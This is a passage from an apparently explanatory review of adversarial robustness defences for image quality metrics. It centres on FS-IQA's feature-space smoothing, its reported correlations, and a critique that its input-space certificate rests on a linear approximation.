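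How much protection the certificate gives depends on the range of the distances. If they run from 0 to 2, a perturbation with a norm of 0.2 can change the distance by at most a tenth of the range, but one with a norm of 6 could in principle change it from one end to the other. Like smoothing, the certificate is therefore most useful against very small perturbations.

The restriction also rules out ordinary pretrained networks such as those in LPIPS and KonCept, whose layers amplify changes. *Stochastic BIQA* reports that the restriction lowers the metric's accuracy and argues that it would be hard to impose on no-reference metrics, which tend to have more complicated designs. Neither *Stochastic BIQA* nor *FS-IQA* included LipSim in its experiments, so it is unclear how LipSim's loss of accuracy compares with that of smoothing. *FS-IQA* treats LipSim as a single robust metric rather than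 a defence for existing ones.

### Adding noise to the features

FS-IQA, published in August 2025, adds noise to an image's features rather than its pixels. A frozen backbone extracts the features before any noise is added, so the noise doesn't hide fine texture or compression damage. A small trained module then reduces the features to 512 numbers between 0 and 1. FS-IQA adds noise to 2,000 copies of these numbers, scores each copy with a small network, and takes the median score. The backbone runs only once per image, and the method works for both no-reference and full-reference metrics.

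Shumitskaya and colleagues compared it with earlier methods, using three no-reference metrics on KonIQ-10k and three full-reference metrics on KADID-10k. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores on unattacked images, at three noise levels.

| Method | No-reference, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Full-reference, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
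| With ordinary denoiser | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| With ranking denoiser | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Compared with the ranking denoiser, FS-IQA improved rank correlation by an average of 31.3% and linear correlation by 30.5%. The abstract gives the improvement as "up to 30.9%", but that figure is close to the average, not the maximum. The gains in the table range from about 6%, for no-reference metrics at σ = 0.1, to about 82%, for full-reference metrics at σ = 0.5.

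Keeping a correlation of 0.91 is impressive, but columns with the same σ don't represent equal guarantees. Noise of 0.5 on pixel values nearly hides the picture, while noise of 0.5 on features has no fixed meaning in pixels. The module that produces the features could make them respond more strongly to the image, which would reduce the effect of the noise but also let a small perturbation move them further. FS-IQA also trains part of the metric on human scores from the same dataset, whereas the smoothing methods leave the metric unchanged. A fair comparison would match the certified norm in pixels and the interval width, and give every method the same training data.

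#### Is the certificate valid?

FS-IQA's guarantee has two parts. If a perturbation moves the features by no more than the noise level σ_f, the median smoothing theorem limits the change in score, and this part is sound. The other part has to establish how large a perturbation of the image can be before it moves the features that far. For this, FS-IQA uses

$$\varepsilon_x=\frac{\sigma_f}{\|J(x)\|_2}$$

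*J*(*x*) is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that shows how much each pixel value affects each feature. Its norm is the largest factor by which a very small change to the image can be magnified in the features. The proof derives the radius from a straight-line approximation of the network around *x*, then treats it as if it applied to the network itself.

An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose changing one pixel value by *z* moves a feature by *z* + 50*z*². The slope at *z* = 0 is 1, so with σ_f = 0.1 the formula gives a radius of 0.1. But a change of 0.1 moves the feature by 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, six times what the certificate allows. The slopes of learned metrics do change over short distances, as the earlier comparison of single-step and many-step attacks showed.

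A valid version needs a limit on the slopes throughout the region around the image:

$$\varepsilon_x\,\max_{\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon_x}\|J(x+u)\|_2\le\sigma_f$$

LipSim meets this kind of condition by design. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer also gives a valid limit for an ordinary network, but that limit is usually so loose that the certified radius would be tiny.

FS-IQA abstains when the Jacobian's norm is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of images. This removes some implausibly large radii but allows others. With σ_f = 0.5 and a norm just above 0.001, the formula gives a radius of almost 500, although a very small slope at one point is weak evidence that the slope stays small that far away. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no picture of 512 × 384 pixels is more than 384 away from a uniform mid-grey one. For a mid-grey image with a Jacobian norm that small, the certificate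 would cover every picture of that size, and all of them would have to score within one interval.

The supplement to the FS-IQA paper includes an experimental check of the limits, which could reveal violations, but finding none wouldn't prove that the approximation holds throughout the region. The most informative test would use gradient steps to search within ε_x for the perturbation that moves the features furthest, then compare that movement with σ_f. Until someone supplies a limit that covers the whole region, FS-IQA's input radius is an estimate, and calling it "certified" is inaccurate. FS-IQA is a clear example of the general mismatch Cullen and colleagues warn of between what certificates can do and how researchers present them.

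#### FS-IQA as an ordinary defence

FS-IQA may still work well as a defence without a proof. Shumitskaya and colleagues attacked KonCept on 100 photographs using ten-step I-FGSM, with attack sizes from 0.02 to 0.25. The undefended metric's scores rose by up to 60%, while FS-IQA's fell. The paper describes the fall as matching human perception but doesn't report human ratings of the attacked images or state which norm the attack sizes refer to. I-FGSM normally limits the change to each pixel value. If it did here, an attack of size 0.25 could change each value by about 64 on a 255-point scale, and the damage would be obvious.

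The paper describes computing the perturbations on KonCept and doesn't mention attacking the complete defended model. An adaptive attacker would follow the gradients through FS-IQA's own feature module and scoring network. The noise should barely hinder this attack, since the score varied by only 0.06% across repeated runs on the same image.

The no-reference metrics took an average of 6.9 seconds to score an image with certification and 33 milliseconds without it. Most of the difference presumably comes from computing the Jacobian, which has 512 rows and 589,824 columns. Shumitskaya and colleagues suggest that real-time users certify a sample of similar images in advance and then score new images in the faster, uncertified mode, because similar data typically have similar certified properties. This could help someone choose between metrics, but a smoothing certificate applies only to the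 image it was computed for, so certifying a sample of ordinary photographs can't guarantee anything about an image that an attacker submits later.
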